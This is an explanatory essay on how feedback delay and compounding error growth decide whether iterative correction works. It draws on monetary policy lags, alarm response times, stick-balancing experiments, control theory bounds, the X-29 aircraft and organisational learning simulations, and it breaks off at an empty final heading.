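# Feedback delay and error growth: when iterative correction works and when it fails

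## What a correction loop is and how delay can defeat it

A correction loop is a repeated cycle in which someone notices an error, chooses a fix, applies it and observes the result. Much of engineering works this way, as do economic policy, legislation and software development. The method is attractive because nobody has to get things right the first time. But it works only if the error is still small enough to fix when the fix takes effect, which is always some time after the error began. If the error has grown beyond repair by then, even a perfect diagnosis doesn't help. Some critics of current plans for aligning advanced AI argue that this condition doesn't hold there. The same condition applies in more ordinary cases, such as whether a plant operator can respond to an alarm in time.

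### The parts of the delay

The feedback delay is the time from when an error starts to when a correction takes effect. The error first has to have an effect that people can observe. People then have to notice it, identify the cause, decide on a fix and apply it, and the fix takes time to work.

In a recession, each part of the delay is long enough to see. According to Lumen Learning's textbook chapter *Policy Implications of the Neoclassical Perspective*, some months often pass before the statistics clearly signal a downturn, and a few more before anyone can confirm that it is a recession and not a blip. Bills go to congressional committees only after that. Milton Friedman's *A Monetary and Fiscal Framework for Economic Stability* (1948) groups the parts into three lags: from the need for action to its recognition, from recognition to action, and from action to its effects. A central bank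 can act very quickly by buying or selling securities. A tax change takes considerably longer, since officials must inform taxpayers and circulate new forms, and a change in government spending on goods and services probably takes the longest.

Friedman thought legal or administrative reform could do little or nothing to shorten the third lag. He also suspected that the ranking of policies by speed roughly reverses at this stage, since government spending puts people to work almost at once, while securities purchases probably take the longest to have an effect. He called much of this analysis conjectural, but if it is right, policymakers who choose the policy they can use soonest may wait longest for it to work.

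The longest part therefore largely determines the total delay. If recognising a problem takes two weeks, deciding takes one, and the remedy needs a year to work, halving the first two saves about ten days out of nearly thirteen months. Reviewing studies of monetary policy, Cagan and Schwartz similarly argued that the Federal Reserve can lose the flexibility it gains from changing the money stock quickly if the change then takes a long time to affect the economy.

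A late correction can do harm even when the error has not grown, because the situation may have changed by then. Friedman worried that a government deficit might stimulate the economy only after other forces had brought about a recovery. Corrections with long and variable lags would then act as another random disturbance, and the policy would enlarge the swings it was supposed to reduce.

### Steady accumulation and compounding

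How much delay a correction loop can tolerate depends on how the error grows before the correction takes effect. If the error grows at a constant rate, like the water level in a tank filling from an open valve, twice the delay causes twice the damage. The time available is then the largest tolerable error divided by that rate.

Chemical engineers routinely do this division and call the result the process safety time. *Process Safety Time*, a glossary entry from the industrial users' association EEMUA, defines it as the period between a failure and the hazardous event that follows if the safety function does not operate. *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time* (Akintoye and Harrow, 2016) estimated it for alarms by dividing the distance between the alarm setting and the dangerous value by the rate at which the temperature, pressure or liquid level changes. The paper then checked the estimates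 against a dynamic simulation, since these quantities seldom change at a constant rate in real equipment.

Akintoye and Harrow studied a distillation column in a petrochemical plant and simulated three faults. In one, they shut off the refrigerant to a condenser, and the temperature at a compressor outlet rose from its normal 62°C past the alarm setting of 80°C towards the design limit of 120°C. An operator has to detect the problem, understand it, decide what to do and act, and the industry guidance they used recommends allowing at least 20 to 30 minutes for this. The alarm setting is 40 degrees below the design limit, so the operator has 20 minutes only if the temperature rises by no more than 2 degrees a minute on average. In all three faults the available time was well below the recommended minimum, and they concluded that an alarm with a human response could not count as effective protection.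 They measured the time to the equipment's design limit as a substitute for the actual point of failure, which engineers often cannot determine, so the real margins may have been somewhat wider.

Compounding is a different matter. A compounding error grows in proportion to its present size, as an epidemic does while each infected person goes on infecting others at the same rate. Its growth rate, written a, is the proportional rate at which it grows if left alone. Its doubling time is 0.69 divided by a (0.69 being the natural logarithm of 2), so an error with a growth rate of 10 per cent a day doubles about every seven days. Dividing the feedback delay τ by the doubling time gives the delay ratio, the number of times the error doubles before a correction takes effect. During the delay the error therefore grows as follows:

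error when the fix takes effect = initial error × 2^(delay ratio)

A 30-day delay would be short for most institutions. The last column of the table shows the effect of halving it.

| Doubling time | Delay ratio at 30 days | Growth of the error in 30 days | Growth in 15 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 0.08 | 1.06 times | 1.03 times |
| One week | 4.3 | about 20 times | about 4.4 times |
| One day | 30 | about a billion times | about 33,000 times |

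An organisation with a 30-day delay would hardly notice the growth of an error that doubles yearly. If the error doubles weekly, the organisation needs a remedy twenty times as large as the one that would have worked on the first day. If it doubles daily, the process will have run its course long before the correction arrives. The error won't actually grow a billionfold, because no real error doubles for ever. An epidemic runs out of people to infect, and a trading firm runs out of money.

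When the error doubles daily, each day cut from the delay halves the error, so small savings of time matter more here than under steady accumulation. They are still not enough to make the loop work. Reducing the growth from a billion times to twenty requires cutting the delay from 30 days to a little over four, and if a single part of the delay takes three weeks, speeding up the other parts cannot achieve that.

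The two kinds of growth are also hard to tell apart at first. If one error of 100 gains 10 a day and another doubles every week, they reach 110 and about 110.4 after one day. After 30 days, the first is 400 and the second is nearly 2,000. Someone who uses the first day's growth to decide how long a problem can wait may therefore misjudge the error's later size by a factor of nearly five.

### Capacity, the point of no return and the halt

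Whether twentyfold growth is a disaster depends on corrective capacity, the largest correction anyone can apply, whether in force, money, authority or staff. This capacity is always finite. A compounding error grows faster as it gets larger, so at some size it outgrows even the strongest correction available. The loop can bring the error back only before it reaches this point of no return, because beyond it the error keeps growing even with the correction at full strength.

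Gunter Stein's *Respect the Unstable*, a 1989 lecture to control engineers published in 2003, illustrates the effect with the X-29, an experimental aircraft so unstable that a pilot could not fly it for long without automatic control. In simulation, engineers gave a version of its control system increasingly large commands. The small ones produced orderly responses. As the commands grew, the control surfaces reached their maximum speed, and with very little further increase the simulated aircraft diverged. Engineers who tested only small commands would have seen the system work and would not have learned how large a command would make it fail.

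Engineers usually know their system's delay better than they know this limit. ISO 26262, the safety standard for road vehicles, defines the fault tolerant time interval as the minimum time from a fault to a possible hazardous event. A car's safety mechanisms must detect the fault and react within that interval. Engineers commonly record the time of the fault precisely but, as *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (2024) points out, they judge subjectively when the hazard begins.

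People usually handle such uncertainty by allowing a margin. Dearden (2022), in *Specifying SIF Response Time*, a briefing note on automatic safety functions in industrial plants, cites the rule of thumb that the response should take less than half the process safety time, and treats it as a judgement about how cautious to be. If an error grows steadily, it has covered half the distance to the point of no return when half the time has passed. But if it compounds and reaches that point after ten doublings, it has covered only about 3 per cent of the distance at half-time, so people need to act when little seems to be wrong.

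Sometimes people can keep an error from growing during the delay by halting the process until feedback arrives, for example by closing a tank's inlet valve. But something must trigger the halt, and that trigger can fail. Akintoye and Harrow recount that at the Buncefield oil depot in England, a faulty level sensor kept the high-level alarm from sounding, and an independent switch that should have cut off the incoming flow also failed. The tank overflowed and the fuel exploded. Stopping the flow would have been simple, but the first part of the delay, the wait for the error to show itself, never ended.

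Other processes have no safe state in which to wait. According to Stein, if an unstable aircraft loses its controller, the crew eject or die. He contrasted this with the Airbus A320, which is stable but has no mechanical linkage between the pilot's stick and the main control surfaces. If the electronic connections fail at altitude, the aircraft can keep cruising and the crew can bring it down with a limited mechanical trim system. The same failure just before touchdown could well be catastrophic, so whether a process allows a halt can depend on when someone needs one.

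### Four ways to rescue a loop

When an error grows faster than a loop can correct it, the remedies are to shorten the delay, slow the growth, increase the capacity for correction, or halt the process while waiting for feedback.

Shortening the delay often means deciding on the response in advance. Friedman preferred tax receipts and transfer payments that adjust automatically when incomes fall, because an automatic reaction has no recognition lag. But automatic rules give up discretion, so whoever writes them must know beforehand what the right reaction will be. Recognizing recessions faster also makes false alarms more likely, because the months economists spend confirming a recession keep them from treating every bad quarter as one.

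Slowing an error's growth helps as much as shortening the delay in the same proportion, because the formula depends only on the ratio of the delay to the doubling time. An error that doubles every two weeks grows by the same factor over a 30-day delay as one that doubles every week does over a 15-day delay. Where the longest part of the delay can't be shortened, slowing the growth may be more practical.

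Extra capacity helps much less when errors compound than when they accumulate steadily. If the available correction doubles, a compounding error can double only once more before it becomes too large to correct. When the error doubles every week, twice the staff or money therefore allows one more week of delay, and a second week requires four times the original amount. Under steady accumulation, twice the room for error allows twice the delay.

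Of the four, only a halt makes the remaining delay harmless, however long it lasts. It does nothing about growth before the halt, so early detection is just as important, and whatever the process would have produced in the meantime is lost.

Forecasting can partly replace feedback. If people can predict an error, they can start correcting it before it appears, and Friedman accordingly allowed that accurate forecasts would make the recognition lag negative. Control theory has a precise version of this idea. *Stabilization of nonautonomous linear parabolic equations with inputs subject to time-delay* (Kunisch and Rodrigues, 2025) shows with a simple example that no correction in fixed proportion to the observed error can stabilise a compounding process once the delay reaches one divided by the growth rate, or about 1.4 doubling times. The paper's solution is to estimate the present state, predict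 what the state will be when a correction issued now takes effect, and base the correction on that prediction. The prediction includes corrections that have been issued but have not yet taken effect, so that the controller does not issue them twice.

Forecasting needs a good model of the process. *Fiscal-Monetary Activism* (1972) collects objections to active economic policy, including Friedman's remark that a policymaker has to predict both what the economy would do if left alone and what the action would do to it. He thought forecasts had such a poor record that he advised relying on a prompt reading of the current situation instead. Compounding magnifies small mistakes. A forecaster who believes that an error doubles every seven days, when it really doubles every six, will expect it to grow about twentyfold in 30 days, but it will grow 32-fold. A longer delay makes a loop depend more on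 forecasts and makes those forecasts less reliable, so forecasting can compensate when a loop is slightly too slow but seldom when it is too slow by many doublings.

Four questions therefore matter for any process proposed to run by trial and error. How long after the error starts, rather than after someone notices it, does the correction take effect? How fast does the error grow in that time, and does it accumulate steadily or compound? How much corrective capacity is available when the fix arrives? Could anyone halt the process while waiting for the fix? The first two need answers in the same units, because whether a month's delay is long depends on the error's doubling time.

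## Balancing an unstable object: the condition derived

A person balancing a stick on a fingertip is running a correction loop. When the stick leans, gravity tips it further, and the further it leans the faster it falls, so the error compounds. The person sees the lean, moves the hand to bring the stick back up and watches the result. Most people can learn to balance a broom handle this way, but nobody can balance a pencil, because it falls faster and human reaction time is about the same in both cases.

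For a uniform stick on a support that can move sideways, mechanics gives the growth rate of a small lean as

a = √(3g / 2L)

where L is the length of the stick and g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared. The growth rate of a one-metre stick is about 3.8 per second, so its lean doubles roughly every 0.18 seconds. A stick a quarter as long has half that doubling time.

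### What people can balance

Milton, Meyer and colleagues (2016), in *Control at stability's edge minimizes energetic costs*, measured how well seated experts balance a stick. The experts' feedback delay was 0.23 seconds, and the shortest stick they could balance for 240 seconds was 32 centimetres long. The lean of a stick that length doubles about every 0.10 seconds, so it doubles more than twice before the hand responds to what the eye has seen.

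Kovacs, Milton and Insperger (2019), in *Virtual stick balancing*, varied the delay while 27 novices balanced a simulated stick on a computer screen by moving a mouse. The equipment took about 0.12 seconds to turn a hand movement into a change on the screen, and the experimenters added up to 0.3 seconds more. To measure each person's own delay, they made the stick vanish for half a second and timed the first correction after it reappeared. That correction took 0.27 seconds on average, about as long as the same people needed to choose between two buttons when a light flashed. For each added delay, the experimenters then searched for the shortest stick that the person could keep within 20 degrees of vertical for 20 seconds in at least one of five attempts.

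The shortest length rose roughly with the square of the total delay, and a curve of this form fitted the results closely for 21 of the 27 people. During the experiment the average total delay increased from about 0.39 to 0.69 seconds, which on such a curve makes the shortest stick about three times as long. The square comes from the formula for the growth rate, because a stick must be four times as long to fall half as fast. Each person therefore failed at roughly the same value of a multiplied by τ, whatever the delay was. This product is the delay ratio times ln 2 (about 0.69), so the limit depended on how many times the lean doubled during the delay.

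Kovacs and colleagues compared the results with a model in which the hand accelerates in proportion to the stick's angle and speed of rotation one delay τ earlier. In the model, nobody can balance a stick shorter than (3/4)gτ². This means the growth rate times the delay, aτ, must stay below √2, or about 1.41, which allows a delay of about two doubling times. All 27 novices needed sticks longer than the model's minimum. The experts managed 32 centimetres, although the minimum for a delay of 0.23 seconds is 39. Explaining either result requires knowing where the limit comes from.

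### The limit in the simplest case

The algebra for a stick is long because a stick has both an angle and a speed. The same kind of limit appears in a process with a single error x, which compounds at the rate a while someone corrects it in proportion to its size one delay ago:

dx/dt = a·x(t) − k·x(t − τ)

The left side is the rate at which the error changes. On the right, a·x(t) is the growth that the error produces by itself, and k·x(t − τ) is the correction, where k is the gain. A larger gain produces a stronger correction for an error of the same size.

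The gain k must be larger than a. If an error x has stayed the same size for a while, its growth adds a·x per unit of time and the correction removes k·x. If k is less than a, the error grows even when it is measured accurately.

There is also a highest workable gain. To find it, look for the borderline case in which the error swings back and forth without growing or shrinking. Such an error has the form x(t) = cos(ωt), where ω measures how fast it swings. Putting this into the equation and matching the cosine and sine terms on the two sides gives

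a = k·cos(ωτ)

ω = k·sin(ωτ)

Dividing one by the other eliminates the gain. If θ stands for ωτ, the angle through which the swing advances during one delay, the result is

tan θ / θ = 1 / (aτ)

Between zero and a quarter-turn, tan θ is larger than θ, so the left side is greater than 1. The equation therefore has a solution in this range only if aτ is less than 1. In that case the highest workable gain is a / cos θ, and any gain between a and a / cos θ makes the error die away.

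As aτ approaches 1, θ shrinks towards zero and cos θ rises towards 1. The highest workable gain then comes down to a, which is also the lowest, and at aτ = 1 no workable gain remains. Longer delays do not help. When aτ is above 1, raising the gain past a gives the error a second growing component instead of removing the one it had, and still higher gains never remove them. A stabilising gain therefore exists only if

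aτ < 1

Kunisch and Rodrigues reported this limit, which equals 1.44 doubling times. The table gives the workable gains for a growth rate of 1. Its last column shows how far the actual gain can be from the middle of the range, in either direction, and still work.

| Delay τ | Delay ratio | Workable gains | Tolerable error in the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.14 | 1 to about 15.1 | 88 per cent |
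| 0.5 | 0.72 | 1 to about 2.54 | 43 per cent |
| 0.9 | 1.30 | 1 to about 1.17 | 8 per cent |
| 1.0 | 1.44 | none | none |

With a delay of 0.1, almost any strong response works. At 0.9 a workable gain still exists, but finding it requires knowing the growth rate and the strength of the remedy to within a few per cent. In practice, a loop therefore becomes unreliable well before the delay reaches the theoretical limit.

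This largely explains why the novices needed longer sticks than the formula gives. In the model used by Kovacs and colleagues, the range of workable responses shrinks to a single point at the minimum length, so only someone who responded with perfect accuracy could balance a stick that short. A 10 per cent error in the response to the angle more than doubles the shortest length at which the model is sure to be stable. From the lengths the novices achieved, the researchers calculated that the novices' responses to the angle could have been off by at most 14 per cent on average, if that was the only inaccuracy. The corresponding limit for responses to the speed of rotation was 40 per cent. Both limits assume that people balance sticks the way the model describes.

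### How a strong correction overshoots

A gain that is too high fails differently from one that is too low. Suppose the growth rate is 1, the delay is 0.5, and the measured error has been 1 at all times up to time 0. With a gain of 0.8, the error reaches 1.32 by time 1 and keeps growing. A gain of 1.5 is in the workable range, and the error falls to 0.27 by time 1. With a gain of 3, the error at time 1 is −1.38, which has the opposite sign and a larger magnitude than the initial error.

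In this last case the error reaches zero at time 0.41. A controller without a delay would stop there, but this one is still responding to the error of 1 that it measured half a unit earlier, so it keeps pushing at full strength. The correction changes direction only at time 0.91, when the measurement of zero takes effect, and by then the error is about −1.3. The correction in the other direction is also too large and too late, and each swing is larger than the last.

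To someone who watches only the latest measurements, every correction seems to be in the right direction, and the growing swings look like a reason to respond more strongly, which makes them worse. Managers can cause similar swings in a supply chain by reordering stock before earlier orders arrive. The remedy is to respond less strongly or to account for corrections that have not yet taken effect, but responding less strongly doesn't help if aτ is above 1.

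### Better controllers and the delay margin

The limit of 1/a applies when each correction is a fixed multiple of a single past measurement. A more elaborate controller can also use the error's rate of change, or combine measurements from many moments. A controller's delay margin is the longest delay for which it works, provided it also works for every shorter delay. Shorter delays matter because engineers often don't know the delay exactly, or because it varies.

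In 2007, Middleton and Miller proved that such improvements have a limit. Ringh, Karlsson and Lindquist (2018), in *Lower bounds on the maximum delay margin by analytic interpolation*, restate the result for linear controllers that follow the same rule at all times. If the process has only one growing component, and it grows without oscillating, no such controller has a delay margin above 2/a, though some come arbitrarily close. This limit is about 2.9 doubling times, twice the limit for simple proportional correction. It is lower for processes that at first move the wrong way when corrected.

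The bound doesn't cover every controller. *An analytic interpolation approach to stability margins with emphasis on time delay* (Ringh, Karlsson and Lindquist, 2019) notes that engineers have designed controllers outside the bound's scope that can keep the system stable over any range of delays fixed in advance, however long. But stability only means that an error eventually dies away after the disturbances stop, and the error can become enormous first.

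### Predicting across the delay

With a known delay and an exact model of the process, a controller can escape the limit by the kind of prediction that Kunisch and Rodrigues proposed. Call the correction issued at time t u(t), which takes effect at t + τ, when the present error will have grown by a factor of e^(aτ). The controller calculates:

predicted error = e^(aτ)·x(t) + the sum of the corrections already issued, each multiplied by its growth until t + τ

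It then sets u(t) to −k times the predicted error. If the prediction is right, the correction matches the error when it takes effect, and the process behaves as if there were no delay. Any gain k above a then stabilizes the process, for any value of aτ.

This doesn't contradict the bound of 2/a, which applies to a controller that must also work for all shorter delays. A linear predictor designed for a delay of 3/a can work at that delay, but it must fail at some shorter one. If people rely on prediction to handle a long delay, they have to know how long the delay is, and a correction that arrives early can be as harmful as one that arrives late.

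Even a perfect predictor cannot foresee random disturbances. A disturbance that arrives now meets its first correction only after a full delay, and it grows in the meantime. Suppose that random disturbances would by themselves add σ² to the variance of the error in each unit of time. A disturbance that arrived a time s ago has since grown by e^(as), so its contribution to the variance has grown by e^(2as). Adding up everything that has arrived within the last delay gives

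smallest possible variance = σ²·(e^(2aτ) − 1) / (2a)

No controller can do better, because it had no information about these disturbances when it issued the current correction. When a and σ are both 1, a delay of one doubling time leaves a typical error (the standard deviation) of 1.2. With five doubling times it is about 23, and with ten about 720. If the disturbances accumulated without growing, the typical error after ten doubling times would be only 2.6. Prediction removes the condition aτ < 1, but each additional doubling time of delay still roughly doubles the remaining error.

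The expert balancers may have used prediction. Insperger and Milton (2017) argue that balancing a 30-centimetre stick with a delay of 0.23 seconds points to a predictive controller, because delayed responses to angle and speed could not balance a stick that short. Some novices also showed a hint of prediction when they moved the mouse before the vanished stick had reappeared, although the experimenters had told them not to. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that they were acting on an internal estimate of the stick's position.

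*Controlling stick balancing on a linear track* found evidence that people balance without prediction in at least one task. In it, 31 people with either one day or many days of practice balanced a stick that could move only along a track. A model with plain delayed feedback fitted their movements better than a model with prediction, in both groups. However, balancing on a track is a different task from balancing on a fingertip, and a model can match the typical size of someone's movements without showing how short a stick they could balance. The experts' 32 centimetres is hard to explain without some form of prediction, but people don't seem to use prediction in every balancing task.

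### The point of no return

So far the correction could be as large as the gain required. Suppose instead that it can reduce the error by at most U per unit of time. With the correction at full strength, the error x changes at the rate a·x − U, which is negative only if x is smaller than U/a, so the correction cannot reduce an error of U/a or more.

An initial error x0 grows to x0·e^(aτ) before the correction starts to act. It is therefore recoverable only if

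x0·e^(aτ) < U/a

Neither a higher gain nor a perfect prediction changes this limit, because it concerns the size of the correction and not how someone chooses it. Solving for the delay gives the time available:

τ < (1/a)·ln(U / (a·x0))

If an error grows at 10 per cent a day and a remedy can remove at most 50 units a day, the point of no return is 500 units. An initial error of 10 units leaves 39 days before full-strength correction has to begin. Halving the initial error to 5 units adds one doubling time, 6.9 days, for a total of 46. Cutting the original 10 units by 90 per cent adds only 23 days. Halving the growth rate adds 53 days, for a total of 92, because it doubles both the doubling time and the point of no return, which rises to 1,000 units.

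The formula gives the outer limit. An error just below U/a shrinks very slowly at first, and a small further disturbance can push it above U/a. If disturbances during the delay often do this, even a controller with a perfect predictor will soon lose control.

People who balance sticks run into the same kind of limit. *Pole balancing on the fingertip* estimated that one subject could keep control up to a lean of 10 degrees and another up to 20 degrees. The study also counted a fall when the hand reached the arm's full extension or the chest. The lean and reach limits are connected because holding a stick at a lean of 20 degrees requires the hand to accelerate at about 3.6 metres per second squared, which moves it about 45 centimetres within half a second of starting from rest. Even someone with quick reactions can therefore run out of reach and drop the stick.

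A limit on the speed of correction has a similar effect, and it also adds to the delay. Saab's JAS 39 Gripen, a fighter aircraft whose instability grew about half as fast as the X-29's, crashed on landing during a test flight in February 1989. According to Stein, the cause was a growing oscillation in which the mechanisms that move the control surfaces had reached their limits. When a surface's turning speed is limited, a large movement takes longer than a small one, so the controller becomes slower when the error is large. Saab redesigned the control laws, but a second aircraft crashed in August 1993 for similar reasons. Another redesign then solved the problem.

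### Stein's calculation for the X-29

In *Respect the Unstable*, Stein used stick balancing to explain why the X-29 had been so hard to control. Its designers had made it slightly unstable at supersonic speed to improve its performance, which made it much more unstable below the speed of sound. In some conditions a pitching error, with the nose too high or too low, grew at a rate of 6 per second, doubling every 0.12 seconds. Stein compared flying it by hand to balancing a one-foot stick with all the weight at the top. With the expert balancers' delay of 0.23 seconds, aτ would be about 1.4, right at the limit for someone who responds to angle and speed.

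Automatic control is much faster, but the electronics, the hydraulics and the aircraft's structure all limit how quickly it can respond. Stein summarised these limits as the available bandwidth, the highest frequency at which the whole system responds dependably. He put it at 40 radians per second for the X-29, or a little over six cycles per second.

He then applied the engineer Hendrik Bode's result for feedback systems. Feedback reduces the effect of disturbances at some frequencies and magnifies it at others. For a stable process, the reductions and magnifications balance exactly when measured on a logarithmic scale and added up over all frequencies. For an unstable process, the total magnification exceeds the total reduction by an amount proportional to the growth rate. Stein compared the designer to someone digging a ditch, who can choose where to pile the dirt but can't get rid of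 it. The magnification has to fit within the available bandwidth, so when the error grows fast and the equipment is slow, the designer has to accept a large magnification at some frequencies.

For an idealised controller, the smallest possible peak is

peak magnification = e^((πa + Ω₁) / Ωₐ)

where Ωₐ is the available bandwidth and Ω₁ is the frequency up to which the aircraft must follow commands well, about 3 radians per second for the X-29. The result is about 1.7, so even the best controller would magnify some disturbances by that factor. Military standards required enough reserve for the aircraft to tolerate an additional lag of 45 degrees of a cycle, and Stein found that 35 degrees was the most his idealised design could achieve. Several design teams had argued for years about which of them was doing something wrong. No team found a controller that met the standard, and the aircraft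 flew under a special exemption. It completed 374 test flights.

Grauer (2025), in *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral*, checked this calculation at NASA against detailed models of the aircraft. In one model, for flight at nine-tenths of the speed of sound, the growth rate was 5.1 per second. The reserve was 35 degrees at a frequency of 14.3 radians per second, so another 0.043 seconds of delay would have made the aircraft unstable.

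Grauer confirmed the figure of 40 radians per second but not Stein's explanation for it. Stein had attributed it to fuselage bending and computer speed. In the models, the hydraulic actuators were the main limit, and the control law had raised the available bandwidth from about 25 to 40 radians per second by compensating for their lag. Good design can therefore raise, but not remove, a limit that Stein had treated as a fixed property of the hardware. Grauer considered the method useful for understanding such limits but too imprecise for setting design requirements.

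Stein's rule of thumb was that the available bandwidth should be at least ten times the growth rate, and the X-29's was less than seven times. He expected later aircraft to be less unstable. NASA's X-59, an experimental aircraft designed to make a quieter sonic boom, has a growth rate of at most about 3.1 per second, half that of the X-29. But its structure also starts to bend at about half the X-29's frequency, around 33 radians per second, so Grauer found it not significantly easier to control.

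## Organisations that learn from late results

Unlike someone balancing a stick, who knows which way to move the hand, a manager often doesn't know which remedy works and has to find out from results that arrive months later. Late results give errors time to grow, make it hard to tell which action caused which result, and tempt people to correct the same error several times.

### Crediting the wrong action

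Suppose a plant manager divides workers' time among production, maintenance and process improvement. He expects an improvement programme to pay off in three months, but it takes about a year. After three months output is lower than before, because the programme has taken hours from production and its benefits have not yet arrived. He concludes that it has failed and puts people back on production. Output rises at once, which seems to prove him right. Breakdowns and quality problems come later, and he may not connect them with that decision.

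This example comes from *Learning from Experience with Delayed Feedback*, a 2002 conference paper by Rahmandad, Repenning and Sterman that became *Effects of Feedback Delay on Learning* (2009). The manager's correction has the wrong sign, because it reduces output in the long run. He would only do more damage if he noticed the next shortfall sooner or responded to it more strongly.

In the conference version, a simulated manager divides 100 units of a resource among three activities in each of 240 periods, or 20 years if a period is a month. The result depends on the amounts A₁, A₂ and A₃ that the manager gives to them:

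payoff = A₁^(1/2) × A₂^(1/3) × A₃^(1/6)

The best division is a half, a third and a sixth. The researchers made the task easy on purpose. The payoff has a single peak, the formula never changes, and the manager sees every payoff immediately and without error. Someone who picks a division at random and never changes it gets 74.5 per cent of the best payoff on average.

They tried four ways of learning. Under reinforcement, the manager gives more resources to activities that accompanied high payoffs and gradually forgets old results. Under myopic search, the manager tries nearby divisions of resources at random and moves towards any that beats the recent average. Under the correlation rule, the manager works out whether payoffs have risen or fallen with each activity and shifts resources accordingly. Under regression, the manager already knows the form of the equation and estimates its exponents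 from all past data.

| Learning rule | Share of best payoff without delay | Periods needed to settle | Loss per period of error about the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 99.7 per cent | 41 | 2.6 points |
| Correlation | 99.8 per cent | 58 | 1.8 points |
| Myopic search | 97.4 per cent | 86 | 1.2 points |
| Reinforcement | 93.8 per cent | 52 | 0.7 points |

Without delay, all four rules came close to the best division. The researchers then delayed the effect of the most important activity by up to 16 periods, while the simulated manager still treated the effect as immediate. As the delay grew, all four rules ended up below 74.5 per cent, which was worse than choosing at random. Even regression failed, although it used the correct equation, because it matched each payoff with decisions from the wrong period.

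The last column of the table comes from another 3,000 simulations, in which the true delay and the manager's estimate of it both varied between 0 and 16 periods. Regression's results worsened the most with each period of error in the estimate, but they started from a higher level and were still the best on average.

Many of the simulated managers settled on a poor division and stopped experimenting. Every small change they tried seemed to make things worse, so their results gave no sign that a much better division existed.

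Rahmandad and colleagues themselves raised the objection that a learner with a false belief about the delay will unsurprisingly go wrong, and that a sensible manager might correct that belief as well. They left this for later research, but doubted that learning the delay would be easy, because it takes a lot of data. Researchers, for example, needed decades to agree on how long capital investment takes to have an effect.

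According to the 2009 article, all four rules reliably find the best division if the manager judges the delay correctly. In the conference version, however, the correlation rule still lost about 1.7 points for each additional period of true delay when the error about the delay was held constant. A manager who knows that results take three periods can work out which direction would have been better three periods ago, but has changed the division since then.

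### Searching for a better strategy

The problem gets harder when a payoff depends on a sequence of actions, as when a firm has to develop a product before it can sell it. Rahmandad (2008), in *Effect of Delays on Complexity of Organizational Learning*, simulated organisations that chose one of three actions in each period. With a delay of four periods, the best strategy was to take one action four times in a row, earning nothing, and then take a different action that earned 1. To find this strategy, an organisation had to learn what each action was worth after each of the 81 possible series of four earlier actions. Each additional period of delay triples the number of series.

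The time an organisation took to settle on a strategy therefore rose exponentially, by a factor of about 2.6 for each additional period of delay. Organisations usually did not settle on the best strategy. Of the organisations in ten randomly chosen runs with a delay of four periods, only one had found it after 40,000 periods. The others kept repeating a cycle of actions that had happened to work early on.

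More experimentation solved this problem in the simulation. When organisations spent the first 60 per cent of the time choosing equally among actions they had tried, 96 per cent of them found the best strategy at a delay of four. But this took 4,000 periods. If a period is a month, an organisation would choose more or less at random for the first 200 years and need more than 300 years in total.

Early lessons were also hard to unlearn. Rahmandad changed the payoffs halfway through some simulations, and afterwards fewer than 1 per cent of the organisations found the new best strategy. Experimenting again didn't help, because their old beliefs soon determined what they tried.

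People show a similar bias towards quick results. In *Delays Impair Learning and Can Drive Convergence to Inefficient Strategies*, Rahmandad and Gary (2020) had participants run a simulated service firm. *Impact of Delays and Noise on Strategies and Performance*, a 2018 conference version of the paper, describes one experiment in which participants set pay and decided how to organise the work. One profitable strategy combined low pay with simple, standardised tasks. Another combined high pay with training and teamwork. It was 50 per cent more profitable in the long run, but its costs came first.

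Of 859 people recruited online, 249 passed a screening test and completed the task attentively. Each faced either short or long delays, and either predictable or noisy results. After four practice rounds of 24 simulated quarters, they chose a final strategy, with a reward for long-term performance. Longer delays moved their choices towards low pay and simple tasks and significantly reduced the firm's performance. Noise also reduced performance, but only when delays were short. The regressions explained at most 7 per cent of the differences between participants, even with age, education and work experience included.

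*Time delays, competitive interdependence, and firm performance* also found that delays hinder learning, but in its model of rival companies they could raise profits. The companies underestimated the rewards of competitive moves whose benefits came late, so they spent less on competing with each other.

### Ordering the same correction twice

Managers can overcorrect even when they know which action works. In the beer distribution game, a classroom exercise developed at MIT, four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week they fill incoming orders from stock and order more beer from their supplier. A delivery takes about four weeks, or three for the factory, and longer if the supplier has run out. Each week, a case in stock costs 50 cents and a case owed to a customer costs a dollar. Customers buy four cases a week at first and eight from week 5 on. Only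 the retailer sees this change, and the players may not talk to each other.

In *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, a 1987 working paper for an article published in 1989, Sterman analysed 11 games with 44 players, including students and senior executives. Teams' costs averaged $2,028. A simple ordering rule with well-chosen settings, using only the information the players had, would have cost $204. Customer demand rose once, by four cases, but the factories' weekly orders rose from 4 to an average peak of 32. Stocks first ran out, leaving large backlogs, and then climbed far above their starting level. Sterman discarded 37 other games because of bookkeeping errors. Those games tended to have higher costs, so the remaining sample probably slightly overstates how well players did.

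He found that a simple rule described most players' orders well:

order = expected demand + α × (target − stock − β × outstanding orders)

Here α is the share of any shortfall that a player orders each week, and β is the share of undelivered orders that the player takes into account. The best value for both is 1. The players averaged 0.26 for α and 0.34 for β, and only five of the 44 took more than two-thirds of their undelivered orders into account.

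One factory player had an α of 0.65 and a β of zero. Facing a shortfall, this player ordered about two-thirds of the missing beer in each of the three weeks before the first delivery arrived, for a total of almost twice the amount needed. The factory ended up with 69 cases in stock. A player at another factory faced larger swings in incoming orders but counted all the beer still to arrive and ordered 35 per cent of the remaining shortfall each week. That factory's orders varied less than the orders it received.

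These swings are the overshoot that an excessive gain causes under delay. A shortage of beer doesn't grow by itself, so the growth rate a in the equation for a simple correction loop is zero. If a player ignores outstanding orders, α is the gain, and the equation then gives a limit of

α × τ < π/2, or about 1.57

For the factory player with an α of 0.65 and a delay of three weeks, the product is 1.95, so the swings grow until other limits stop them, such as the rule that orders can't be negative. With the average α of 0.26, a player who ignores outstanding orders stays below the limit as long as deliveries take less than about six weeks. The normal delay is four weeks, but deliveries can easily take more than six when a supplier runs out of stock, so one player's overreaction can make another player's cautious ordering unstable.

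Counting outstanding orders removes the problem, just as counting corrections already issued does for a predictive controller, so an α of 1 is safe when β is also 1.

Overcorrection also led the players to misjudge causes. After the game, Sterman asked them to sketch what customers had ordered. Most drew a steep rise followed by a collapse, and many blamed their results on fickle customers. Some refused to believe the true figures. The players often suggested better demand forecasts as a remedy, but a player who ignores outstanding orders would still order too much even with a perfect forecast.

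### When unresolved work compounds

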